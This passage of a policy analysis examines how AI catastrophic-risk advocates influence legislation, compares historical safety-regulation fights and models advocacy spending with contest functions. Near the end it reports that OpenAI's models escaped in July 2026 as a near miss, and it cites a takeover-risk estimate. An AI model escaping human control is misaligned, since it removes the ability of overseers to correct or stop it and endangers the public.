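Risk advocates can also make legislators' work easier by writing bills and answering technical questions, the kind of free help that Hall and Deardorff describe. Such help was in high demand in September 2026. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" for powerful models, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test them. John Kennedy also planned a kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

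Risk advocates can help draft AI safety bills, including deciding which models a bill covers, what counts as losing control and who may order a shutdown. Their best evidence of this influence is SB 53, which two of them sponsored, and the edits that three congressional offices accepted from the Center for AI Policy. But good drafting can't by itself win votes, and Roll Call found no AI safety bill with a critical mass of support.

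Companies can draft bills too, as Anthropic did, but they may face more suspicion. In Verasight's poll, 43% of respondents said industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said mainly to protect the public.

Fellowships put specialists inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays technical experts to work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can explain a technical dispute to a legislator sooner than an outside group that has to wait for a meeting. The Democrat who criticized extreme predictions also told Solender that it would be a waste to have staff learn extensively about AI if a special committee could do it for them. A fellow could give an office like that one expertise without adding to its payroll.

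No public record shows which parts of a bill a fellow wrote, so the effect of fellowships on legislation is very hard to measure. The fellowships have also caused a backlash. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which also supported groups lobbying on AI risk, was funding Horizon's fellows. Critics argued that one donor was paying both outside advocates and the staff who heard from them.

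That is a fair concern even if each fellow works only for the host office, because a shared funder can influence which specialists are available without telling any of them what to say. The concern also applies to industry. Later that year, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund congressional AI fellows through a scientific association. Publishing each fellow's funding and drawing on more donors would answer much of the criticism in both cases.

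Advocates also use briefings to try to reach legislators who have never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It says on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts rank AI's extinction risk with that of nuclear war. By May 2025, its staff had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers and asked them to support its campaign publicly. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that scores of UK parliamentarians had joined a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

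A public list of supporters can reassure a legislator who fears looking foolish for taking a position alone. But signing doesn't commit anyone to a vote, and lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be more sympathetic than their colleagues. A fair test of briefings would be to offer them to a random half of a group of legislators and compare what the two halves did.

### Allies with other priorities

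Allies can speak to legislators whom risk advocates can't easily reach. A conservative senator may ignore a San Francisco nonprofit but listen to parents or pastors in her state. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The signers included Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Obama adviser Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

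Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders later appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Mainstream Democrats have taken up the issue too. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, urges Congress to address the danger of AI that automates AI research.

This breadth was most useful in 2025, when child-safety groups, musicians and Republican governors helped defeat the freeze on state AI laws. It was less useful for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed even though the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged him to sign it.

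A coalition can block a law much more easily than it can write one. Members who fear for children, jobs or human survival can all reject a freeze on state laws, but they want different laws in its place. Lori Trahan used the Pro-Human AI Assembly to promote her House bill, but some safety advocates oppose its three-year pre-emption of state laws. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

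### Anger about data centers

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and all but one went against the data centers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two commissioners for supporting a Meta project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

These voters were mainly worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger about pollution. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a tax break for data centers that could cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They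 Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). None of these demands concerns what an AI model can do or who may release it, and voters could oppose data centers without believing that AI might cause extinction.

Even the measured level of opposition to data centers depends on how the question is asked. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of respondents opposed new construction in their area, 21% favored it and 30% were neutral, while the exit poll found 76% opposed. Excluding the neutral answers raises Annenberg's figure to 70%, so much of the difference probably comes from offering people a middle option. Annenberg also found that 41% of workers feared losing their job or hours to AI, which is a separate complaint with different remedies.

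Limits on construction could still affect catastrophic risk by slowing the growth of computing power. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. But companies could build elsewhere, and a delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. The moratorium that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa proposed would end once the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and a company could comply with all of those laws and still train a dangerous model.

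Legislators can also satisfy this anger without addressing catastrophic risk. In September, Johnson planned a House vote on a narrow data center bill while showing no interest in broader AI rules. Risk advocates may gain more from the new members whom the backlash helped elect, especially if those members now distrust AI companies in general. But any such gain would show up in votes on testing or release rules, and the new Congress hasn't held any yet.

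### What more money would add

Drafting, fellowships and briefings grow most directly with money. The other assets depend more on events, reputation or shared interests.

| Asset | What money can add | What it can't easily buy |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Polls and ads that make legislators notice it | Voters who rank AI above the cost of living |
| Scientific standing | Staff and reports | A reputation for independence |
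| Insider warnings | Legal help and publicity | A believable warning, since payment would make people doubt it |
| Drafting | More lawyers and engineers | A committed sponsor |
| Fellowships | More fellows | Trust, if one donor funds most of them |
| Alliances | Organizers and joint campaigns | Agreement on what the law should say |
| Briefings | More meetings | Votes |

The industry has more money to expand the same three activities, and it can also hire the advocates' experts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. People who work for a developer can still speak out, as Hubinger and Marks showed, but Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. A small advocacy group that loses its only specialist to an AI company may need months to find another, and it probably can't match the salary.

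## When have outspent movements won safety regulation of a technology?

Campaigners with little money have beaten rich industries, most often after a disaster or a scandal. Four examples are the US drug law of 1962, the car safety law of 1966, California's privacy law of 2018 and the right-to-repair laws of the 2020s. Campaigners lost two comparable fights, over a federal consumer agency in 1978 and food labels in 2012, and those defeats help show which conditions mattered. The privacy and repair laws protect people's data and property more than their safety, but they put new duties on some of the companies that now lobby on AI.

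The histories give spending figures only for the two California ballot campaigns, on privacy and food labels. For the other four fights, they describe the industry as richer but give no total for its spending.

### Drugs after thalidomide

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the price of medicines. A former drug company executive told him that some products didn't work, and the law didn't explicitly require them to. In 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over drug testing. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House didn't back it at first, according to agency historian John Swann in FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kefauver said the drug companies' lobby made "the steel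 boys look like popcorn vendors," according to Xconomy's *The Enduring Success of a Healthcare Radical*.

Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, was refusing to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was poor. Companies had sold it in more than 40 countries. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

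American newspapers barely covered the story until Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's role to the Washington Post. The paper put it on the front page on 15 July 1962, according to Capital & Main, a California news site. Drug companies had argued that more testing would hurt patients by keeping drugs off the market, but the public reaction overwhelmed them. President Kennedy signed the law in October.

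The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendment required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It also required informed consent from patients in trials and gave the FDA control over prescription drug advertising. Drug prices, the original subject of Kefauver's investigation, stayed high.

The law didn't fit the disaster especially well either. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the US market. Kelsey had held it up under the existing 1938 law. But the new rules did address a failure in the US, where the manufacturer had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors in a loosely supervised trial and about ten babies were born with defects as a result.

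### Ralph Nader and the carmakers

Car crashes killed 49,000 Americans in 1965. Carmakers blamed drivers and roads, and state governments mostly accepted this, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). That March, Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on what the federal government should do. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, was an unpaid adviser to his subcommittee while writing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car design.

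General Motors (GM) turned Nader into a celebrity by trying to discredit him. The company hired private detectives, who questioned his friends and relatives about his politics and sex life, and two men followed him into a Senate office building. *A Moment in Time*, an official history, reports that when the subcommittee's chief counsel heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed" (Weingroff, 2021). GM's president apologized at a televised hearing on 22 March 1966, and Nader's book became a bestseller.

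Six months later President Johnson signed a law that let the government set safety standards for every new car and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. The final House vote was 365–0. As with the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws, the lopsided result followed a real fight. According to Time's *Autos Set for Safety*, carmakers had insisted they could regulate themselves and accepted regulation only when they saw they were losing.

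Nader had a good deal of help against GM. Ribicoff's subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses, and the president had proposed his own bill before GM apologized. The government supplied much of the staff and publicity that a campaign would otherwise have had to buy.

### A ballot threat in California

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco Bay Area property developer, wanted a law requiring companies to tell people what personal data they were selling and to stop selling it if asked. He planned to put it to California's voters in November 2018. Swift (2018) reported that June, in *Real estate mogul champions California privacy measure as tech battle brews*, that Mactaggart had spent $3.3 million of his own money on the campaign in six months.

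Technology companies had begun to fund the opposition. Amazon, Microsoft and Uber gave $445,000 within a few weeks, according to *State records show opposition to California privacy initiative*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Mactaggart had spent more than that, so he may not have been outspent by the time he won, although his opponents could have outspent him by November.

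California lets sponsors withdraw a ballot measure up to a deadline in late June, and Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if legislators passed a similar bill first. With two days left, they still hadn't, according to Gizmodo's *California Has 48 Hours to Pass This Privacy Bill*. They passed it before the deadline, so the measure never went to a vote.

Companies had good reason to accept the bill, because California's legislature can amend an ordinary law much more easily than one that voters pass. According to IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, Mactaggart and his two partners knew they were giving up that protection against amendment. The timing also helped, because Facebook was in the middle of a scandal over its handling of users' data. "Everyone who could have blocked it didn't," Mactaggart says in IAPP's *The quick and involved work behind CaCPA*.

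### The right to repair

Right-to-repair laws make manufacturers supply the manuals, parts and tools that owners and independent shops need to fix a product. Some also ban "parts pairing," in which software stops a replacement part from working properly unless the manufacturer approves it. No disaster prompted these laws. Campaigners needed about a decade and hundreds of bills, filed in nearly every state, to get laws passed in seven states, according to Reed Smith's *Navigating the Growing Thicket of Right to Repair Laws*. By July 2026, 13 states had some version, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026).

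The campaign's main organizers include the consumer group PIRG and iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides and sells parts. They could start with narrow categories of products whose owners attract public sympathy. For example, iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies* describes how Washington State passed a separate law for wheelchairs, which covers the software that manufacturers can use to block independent repairs.

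Manufacturers were also divided. Waste Dive, a trade publication, reports that Apple, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have supported some repair bills, while electronics trade groups warned about security and amateur repairs.

Each state law also made the next one cheaper to obey, since a company that has written a manual for Californians can give it to Texans. Fair Share's *More than one-quarter of Americans covered by Right to Repair in 2026* notes that some companies refuse to do this and limit repair access to states that require it. But Fair Share expected state laws, without any help from Congress, to cover at least 35.5% of Americans by the fall of 2026, after Connecticut's and Texas's took effect.

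### Two defeats

By 1978 Nader was famous and had far more support than in 1966. He wanted a small federal office, with a budget of about $15 million, to argue for consumers before other agencies. President Carter, the Speaker of the House and 150 groups backed it, and polls showed the public in favor by two to one, according to a February 1978 article republished in Clean Up City of St. Augustine's *1978 Agency for Consumer Protection* (2022). The House rejected the bill 189–227 (Voteview, *95th Congress > House > Vote 747*).

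The US Chamber of Commerce led the lobbying against the consumer agency bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress*. Both sides said afterward that business had decided the vote. The National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved "all the credit" for alerting Congress, in a message quoted in a 1978 article republished by Common Dreams (2023). In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader blamed campaign contributions and wrote that House members had told him they liked the bill but couldn't risk alienating business donors.

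Both had reason to favor that explanation, because the association wanted to impress its members and Nader had to explain a defeat. The voting record suggests that support had been shrinking for years. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the House passed a version by 344–44 in the 1971–72 Congress, but a Senate filibuster killed it. In the 1975–76 Congress the House passed another by only 208–199, and President Ford promised a veto. Support therefore fell from 89% of the House vote to 51% and then 45%. Supporters had a House majority for years but never had both chambers and the president at the same time.

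The other defeat is the clearest case of lopsided spending. Proposition 37, on California's ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on genetically modified food. Opponents spent $45.6 million and supporters $8.9 million, about five to one, according to Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012). The seed company Monsanto alone gave $8.1 million, nearly as much as all the supporters spent. The measure started with better than two-to-one support. It lost by 48.6% to 51.4%, according to the official record in *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012).

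The race was so close that the opponents' advertising could easily have made the difference, but the measure itself gave them good arguments. It contained exemptions that opponents called favors to special interests, and they warned of "shakedown lawsuits," according to an analysis by the UC Davis School of Law (2012). HuffPost's *Prop 37 Defeated* reports that newspapers including the Los Angeles Times opposed the measure, partly because of how it was written. A better-drafted measure might have won with the same $8.9 million.

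### After the laws passed

Three of the four wins later lost some of their force. Before the 1966 law was signed, carmakers had appointed a former under secretary of state, at about $100,000 a year, to deal with the new regulators. They had already avoided criminal penalties, which the industry fought harder than anything else in the bill, according to the Center for Auto Safety (2016), an advocacy group. The Levin Center's summary of the law lists only monetary penalties.

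The fight over airbags shows how long a safety rule can be delayed. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, counted about 60 official notices on the requirement that cars protect people who don't buckle up. In 1972 regulators ordered airbags or automatic seatbelts in all new cars built after August 1975. They postponed the rule, suspended it in 1976, brought it back in 1977 and dropped it in 1981, a year after estimating that it would eventually save 9,000 lives a year.

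Industry pressure wasn't the only obstacle to the rule. One transportation secretary suspended it because he expected drivers to resist it. In 1981, though, regulators dropped the rule because of the carmakers' plan to comply as cheaply as possible. The regulators explained that carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in 99% of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of them. Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court told the regulators to reconsider.

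Carmakers also got a later bill weakened in Congress. A 2010 proposal would have allowed unlimited fines for safety violations, but the House version capped them at $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). By then the industry was spending about $50 million a year on lobbying.

California legislators published their first amendments to the privacy law within months. AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA Has A New, Tougher* reports that Mactaggart was so disturbed by the advertising and technology lobbies' efforts to weaken the law that he started another ballot campaign. This time the measure went to a vote, as Proposition 24 in 2020, and passed.

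Compliance with the repair laws is weak. PIRG researchers requested the materials the law requires for 25 products and couldn't get a manual for 48% of them or spare parts for 44%, according to a release carried by Mass Insider (2025). In Trellis' *Circularity gets help from consumer power in the tech repair fight*, PIRG's Nathan Proctor complains of "hostile compliance," meaning that companies technically obey the law but defeat its purpose.

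Of the four, the drug law seems to have held up best. One likely reason is that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so delay costs the company money, whereas carmakers could keep selling cars while they delayed the airbag rule. The law also made the FDA check whether drugs approved since 1938 worked, according to the FDA.

### What the winners had in common

The table compares the six fights with the current one over catastrophic AI risk. The entries are judgments, and a few could reasonably be different.

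| Fight | Disaster or scandal | Identifiable victims | Divided industry | Legislative champion | Alternative route | Cheap technical fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 (won) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Car safety, 1966 (won) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy, 2018 (won) | Yes | Partly | No | Late | Ballot | Partly |
| Repair, 2020s (won) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other states | Yes |
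| Consumer agency, 1978 (lost) | No | No | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| Food labels, 2012 (lost) | No | No | Partly | No | Ballot | Yes |
| Catastrophic AI risk, 2026 | Scandals and near misses | No | Yes | Yes | State laws | For some risks |

Identifiable victims are the only factor present, at least partly, in every win and absent from both defeats. A disaster or scandal fits the same pattern except in the case of the repair laws. The 1978 campaign lost despite having a champion and the president's support, and the 2012 campaign lost despite having a cheap fix and a ballot measure. Six well-known fights are far too few to establish any of this statistically.

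### How AI compares

AI companies are more divided over regulation than drugmakers or carmakers were in the 1960s. Anthropic has endorsed state safety laws and OpenAI now supports several, so a legislator can cite one developer against another. Risk advocates also have allies in both parties. But Kefauver and Ribicoff ran subcommittees and could call witnesses whenever they liked. Democrats who want stricter AI rules will be able to do the same from January 2027.

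States offer an alternative route, as they did for right-to-repair. California's ballot may offer another, and it needn't be expensive. Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, nearly six times what Mactaggart had spent by June 2018. But a ballot threat works only if companies think they might lose, and an early lead in the polls can disappear quickly, as Proposition 37's did. Congress could also override a state law on AI, whether legislators or voters passed it.

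Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be a cheap way to reduce some of the risk, because it would make it harder to use AI's advice to build a pathogen. Loss of control has no simple fix comparable to the seatbelt. Developers can publish safety plans and pay for audits, but neither guarantees that a more capable model will stay under control. Some companies might also treat a safety plan as carmakers treated detachable automatic seatbelts, as a way to comply with a rule without improving safety much.

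Unlike earlier movements, catastrophic-risk groups have no victims' parents who can testify, because nobody has died in an AI catastrophe. Congress has acted for people whom AI has already harmed, most clearly in the Take It Down Act on sexual images. Risk advocates could attach their proposals to similar laws, much as Kefauver's bill passed because of a disaster it only partly addressed. But legislators might help the existing victims and drop the catastrophic-risk proposals, for example by passing a law that protects children from chatbots without addressing bioweapons.

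Scandals may be a partial substitute. The scandal over GM's detectives made it hard for senators to side with GM, even though it had nothing to do with how dangerous cars were. The reports about Nvidia's chief executive seem to have had a similar effect in the debate over limiting chip sales to China. Advocates can't plan for such scandals, though companies sometimes create them by attacking a critic.

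### Waiting for a disaster

Disasters have twice led to drug safety laws. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze, having tested it for taste but not for safety. Patients died, and in 1938 stalled bills in Congress became law. Federal car safety law took far longer and came only after crashes had killed more than 1.5 million Americans.

People could learn from those disasters because most of the country survived them, which may not be true of the worst AI risks. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity, there might be no working legislature to respond. Even a recoverable catastrophe could kill more people than thalidomide harmed. Risk advocates therefore can't count on winning after a disaster, although history suggests that is when they would be most likely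 to win.

A near miss would be a much better trigger, and the events of 1962 are encouraging. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, so most of the victims were abroad, but the Post's story about a tragedy the country had largely avoided still led to a law within three months. Kefauver's bill was ready after years of hearings, and his staff knew which reporter to call. The facts alone hadn't been enough, since a doctor had described the birth defects to Congress that spring and the press had mostly ignored her.

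The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a near miss of this sort. Five months later, Congress hadn't passed a safety law. It moved faster in 1962, but in 1966 about six months separated GM's apology from the signing, so it is too early to conclude that the incident has failed to produce a law. Legislators could also conclude from a near miss that the danger was small because nobody died.

The repair laws are the best precedent for winning without a disaster, but they took a decade, and many AI researchers doubt there is that much time. The laws also required much less of companies. A phone maker that has to publish a manual can keep selling phones, while an AI developer may lose its most valuable product if the government blocks its model.

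## What does the imbalance imply about how neglected risk advocacy is?

People who cite the spending imbalance often argue that advocacy is neglected because the AI industry outspends risk advocates, and that another dollar or person would therefore achieve unusually much there. *Stop donating to AI safety research* compares more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and urges donors to move gifts from research charities to advocacy groups.

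The first step is right about lobbying, though these two figures exaggerate the gap because large technology companies' totals cover every subject they lobby on, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) probably spent at least three times as much as the Action Fund. It doesn't hold for the 2026 elections, where the two sides spent similar sums.

The second step conflates how few people and dollars support the risk advocates with how many oppose them. Only the first fits the usual meanings of neglectedness, none of which includes the size of the opposition. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) lists three: more resources would pay for more promising projects, someone cares about the problem much more than the rest of society does, or few people and dollars currently go toward solving it.

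80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses a formula to estimate the good an extra dollar does. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the formula multiplies a problem's importance by its solvability (how much of the problem a 1% increase in resources would solve) and its neglectedness (one divided by the resources already devoted to it). Opponents' spending can enter this formula only through solvability, which a rich opponent will usually lower.

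### How much is another million worth?

A contest function turns the efforts of two opposing sides into each side's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known one to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win favors from government. It appears in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) in its simplest form. If the advocates spend x and their opponents spend y, the advocates' chance of winning is

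x / (x + y)

Advocates who spend $5 million against $20 million therefore have a 20% chance. Differentiating with respect to x gives the value of a little more money:

[(x + y) − x] / (x + y)² = y / (x + y)²

The table applies both formulas to some round numbers, in millions of dollars. (A full extra million adds slightly less than the last column shows, because each dollar adds less than the one before.)

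| Advocates (x) | Opponents (y) | Advocates' chance | Gain per extra million, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 0.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.8% | 9.1 |

When the advocates have $5 million and their opponents' spending rises from $20 million to $100 million, the value of another million to the advocates falls from 3.2 points to 0.9. If the advocates' own spending then rises to $50 million, it falls to 0.4. Lower spending by the advocates (x) always makes their next dollar more valuable, but higher spending by their opponents (y) does so only until y equals x. The effect of y on the value of a dollar is (x − y) / (x + y)³, which is positive when y is below x and negative when it is above. For a given x, another dollar is therefore worth most when the two sides spend the same amount, and it changes little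 when the opponents spend far more or far less.

The ratio of the two sides' spending is therefore a poor guide to the value of an extra dollar. Opponents outspend advocates 20 to one in both the third and last rows, but an extra million dollars adds ten times as much in the last row.

The same holds for real figures. Risk advocates spent roughly $3.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, against $83 million by eight large firms, and another $1 million from the advocates would add 1.1 points. In the election spending of late June 2026, when the pro-safety side was ahead by $28 million to $22 million, another $1 million would add 0.9 points. The next dollar therefore has about the same value under the formula whether the advocates are far behind or ahead. The gain is much larger, at 7 points, under the middle estimate for lobbying on federal pre-emption, which is about $3 million against $7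 million.

These are gains in the chance of winning different things, so they aren't enough on their own to rank the options. But they show that someone arguing for giving to advocacy should emphasize how little the advocates spend rather than how much the industry spends.

### Public support and small efforts

The simple formula treats both sides' dollars as equally persuasive and ignores any advantage of scale. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version, in which a side's spending x counts as a·xʳ. The weight a measures how effective that side's spending is, and the exponent r measures how the return changes as spending grows.

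The weight could account for public support. Brad Carson estimates $50 million and 85% support for his side, against $100 million and 15% for the other. If support made each of his side's dollars 85/15, or about 5.7, times as effective, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 74%. Another million dollars would then add slightly less to that chance, 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.44, because the side would already be ahead. A side with $5 million against $100 million is so far behind that the same weight would make its next million about four times as valuable. That weight is surely too high, since few people base their vote on AI.

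The exponent r matters more for very small groups. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with r below 1 "poor-rewarding." The table shows the gain in percentage points from another million, assuming both sides have equal weights.

| Spending | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million against $20 million | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
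| $5 million against $100 million | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $50 million against $100 million | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If r is 2, advocates with $5 million against $100 million have a 0.25% chance of winning, and another $1 million barely changes it. Each dollar raises their chance by more than the last until they are spending about 58% as much as their opponents. In that case, a donor does best to give either enough to make the fight close or nothing. If r is 1 or less, the first dollars are the most valuable.

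Nobody has measured r for AI policy, but there are reasons to think small efforts achieve little. A bill needs a majority, so persuading a tenth of the Senate may change nothing. New groups also have to get set up before they can achieve much. *A cause can be too neglected* describes how a new organization working on an obscure animal welfare issue has nobody experienced to hire and must build its knowledge from scratch. The Center for AI Policy had the same problem in its first months.

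Persuasion may also take repetition. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Its author expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, and wants several independent groups to repeat the same message. This argues for more advocacy, but also implies that one small group working alone may be wasting its money.

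On the other hand, a well-drafted amendment can be cheap and useful if a legislator already wants to act, in which case the first dollars would do the most good. The 98-issue study found little relationship between money and winning, which suggests a low r, where neither side's money has much effect.

The gains in both tables are probably much too large. Kang's estimates for energy policy imply that $1 million spent supporting a bill raised its chance of passing by less than 0.02 points, while $1 million spent opposing one lowered it by up to 0.4 points. Those estimates are uncertain, but they suggest advocates could get more from defending state AI laws against pre-emption than from trying to pass a federal law.

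All versions of the formula rest on an especially doubtful assumption, that multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the odds unchanged. He and colleagues explain that this is one of a few simple axioms from which economists derived the formula. It implies that a group with $5,000 facing an opponent with $100,000 has the same chance as one with $5 million facing $100 million, even though $5,000 wouldn't pay a lobbyist for a month.

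### Stakes and opponents who respond

A gain in the chance of winning is worth more if the prize is larger. The CeSIA essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and about 19% under a strong international agreement. If he is right, raising the chance of such an agreement by 0.1 percentage points would reduce the risk by 0.026 percentage points, which could justify a very expensive campaign. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero would conclude from the same contest function that such a campaign isn't justified.

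The stakes also affect how much opponents spend. Suppose an industry would lose V if a bill passed, and spends whatever maximizes its expected profit. If advocates spend x, the industry will spend √(Vx) − x. With V at $125 million and the advocates spending $5 million, the industry spends $20 million. If the advocates spend $6 million, the industry spends $21.4 million, and the advocates' chance of winning rises from 20% to 21.9%. It would have risen to 23.1% if the industry hadn't responded.

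As long as the industry is outspending the advocates, its response takes away at most half of the gain from a small increase in advocacy spending. If the advocates spent more than a quarter of V, the industry would begin to cut back. Langtry (2022), in *Inside the West Wing*, models lobbying as this kind of contest between a government and many interest groups, and finds the same rise and fall in each group's lobbying effort.

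Real opponents may respond more strongly than this, because beating one bill or candidate can discourage others. In the New York primary, Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores roughly doubled between February and April 2026, to $2.3 million (Francia 2026, *The $2.3M Attack on Alex Bores in NY-12*). It then more than tripled by the June vote, and Public First's spending for him grew even faster. Each side probably spent more because the other did, although both would also have spent more as the vote approached.

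Counter-mobilization can hurt the industry too. Seo, a management researcher at Texas A&M University, argues that a company's advocacy can mobilize people and rival firms who hold the opposite view. Public First Action's surge in donations is probably an example. Bores eventually lost, but his odds on a prediction market rose from 26% to 36% in three days that April, according to Francia, who took the attacks as a sign that the super PAC considered Bores a serious threat.

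Langtry's model also suggests a strategy for a group with limited resources. In the model, a government that can't make deals spreads its effort over every fight, while one that can make deals concedes some issues to interest groups in return for their help and concentrates on winning the rest. His main example is the Obama administration, which dropped plans to allow imports of cheaper medicines while the drug industry paid for advertising supporting the 2010 health care law.

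Risk advocates have far less to offer than a president, but they could make a similar trade by accepting narrow pre-emption of state laws in exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models. If they can fight only two or three bills properly, the industry's total lobbying budget matters less than what it would spend on those bills.

### Pulling the rope sideways

If opponents make measures harder to pass, advocates might look for measures that nobody opposes. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this in a 2007 Overcoming Bias post, *Policy Tug-O-War*. He pictures policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, and public debate as a tug-of-war along a few of them, such as more or less regulation. Someone who joins one of the teams will barely move the rope, and has little reason to be confident that the team is right. Hanson advises pulling the rope sideways. On taxes,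 that would mean changing what the government taxes but not the overall level.

Few people will resist a proposal that falls outside the main political dispute, and since few have thought about the question, there may be easy improvements left to find. Hanson admits that such proposals struggle more to get support and attention.

Taken literally, the contest function implies that any spending at all wins if opponents spend nothing (y = 0). In practice, advocates still have to overcome inertia. Suppose inertia is equivalent to $10 million of opposing spending, and a group spends $1 million. With no organized opponents, the group has a 9% chance of winning, and another $1 million adds about 8 percentage points. With $100 million of organized opposition as well, another $1 million adds only 0.9 points. These numbers favor Hanson's advice, though the size of the inertia is a guess.

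*Pulling the rope sideways empirical test results* describes how a group of friends tested the metaphor of pulling sideways with a real rope. Two teams of six pulled against each other. A thirteenth person who helped the weaker team seemed to put it ahead, but one who pulled sideways hardly bent the rope. The test isn't evidence about politics, but a commenter on the post made the better point that political teams work harder when the other side gains a recruit, and neither has people ready to respond to a sideways pull.

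Screening synthetic DNA orders could reduce AI risk without much opposition from AI companies, since it costs them almost nothing. But the CeSIA essay uses it as an example of how slowly even easy measures advance. The federal government's AI action plan mentioned screening, but it still wasn't mandatory by mid-2026. Weak opposition isn't enough if no legislator makes the measure a priority.

The larger problem is that the measures likely to reduce catastrophic risk the most, such as letting a regulator stop a release, would cost the companies money, so the companies will contest them however they are worded. Hanson's advice is therefore best for choosing early goals and for adding useful details to bills already advancing.

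### Could more advocacy do harm?

In the contest function, more spending can't hurt the side that spends it. Funders who worry about partisanship and bad laws would disagree. The CeSIA essay replies, much as the Center for AI Policy's former staff member does, that AI policy is already partisan, and adds that existing rules are already flawed. That weakens the objection, but partisanship can get worse. Risk advocates needed Republican senators to stop the 2025 freeze on state AI laws, and would need Republican votes or Trump's signature to pass a federal law in 2027.

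The writer Dean Ball's version of the objection is harder to answer. According to the essay, he takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously but expects early action to lock in bad rules, so he wants stronger evidence before the government intervenes. The essay replies that the disagreement is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, since waiting is far more dangerous if the odds are close to even. This reply is persuasive only for measures that would reduce the risk.

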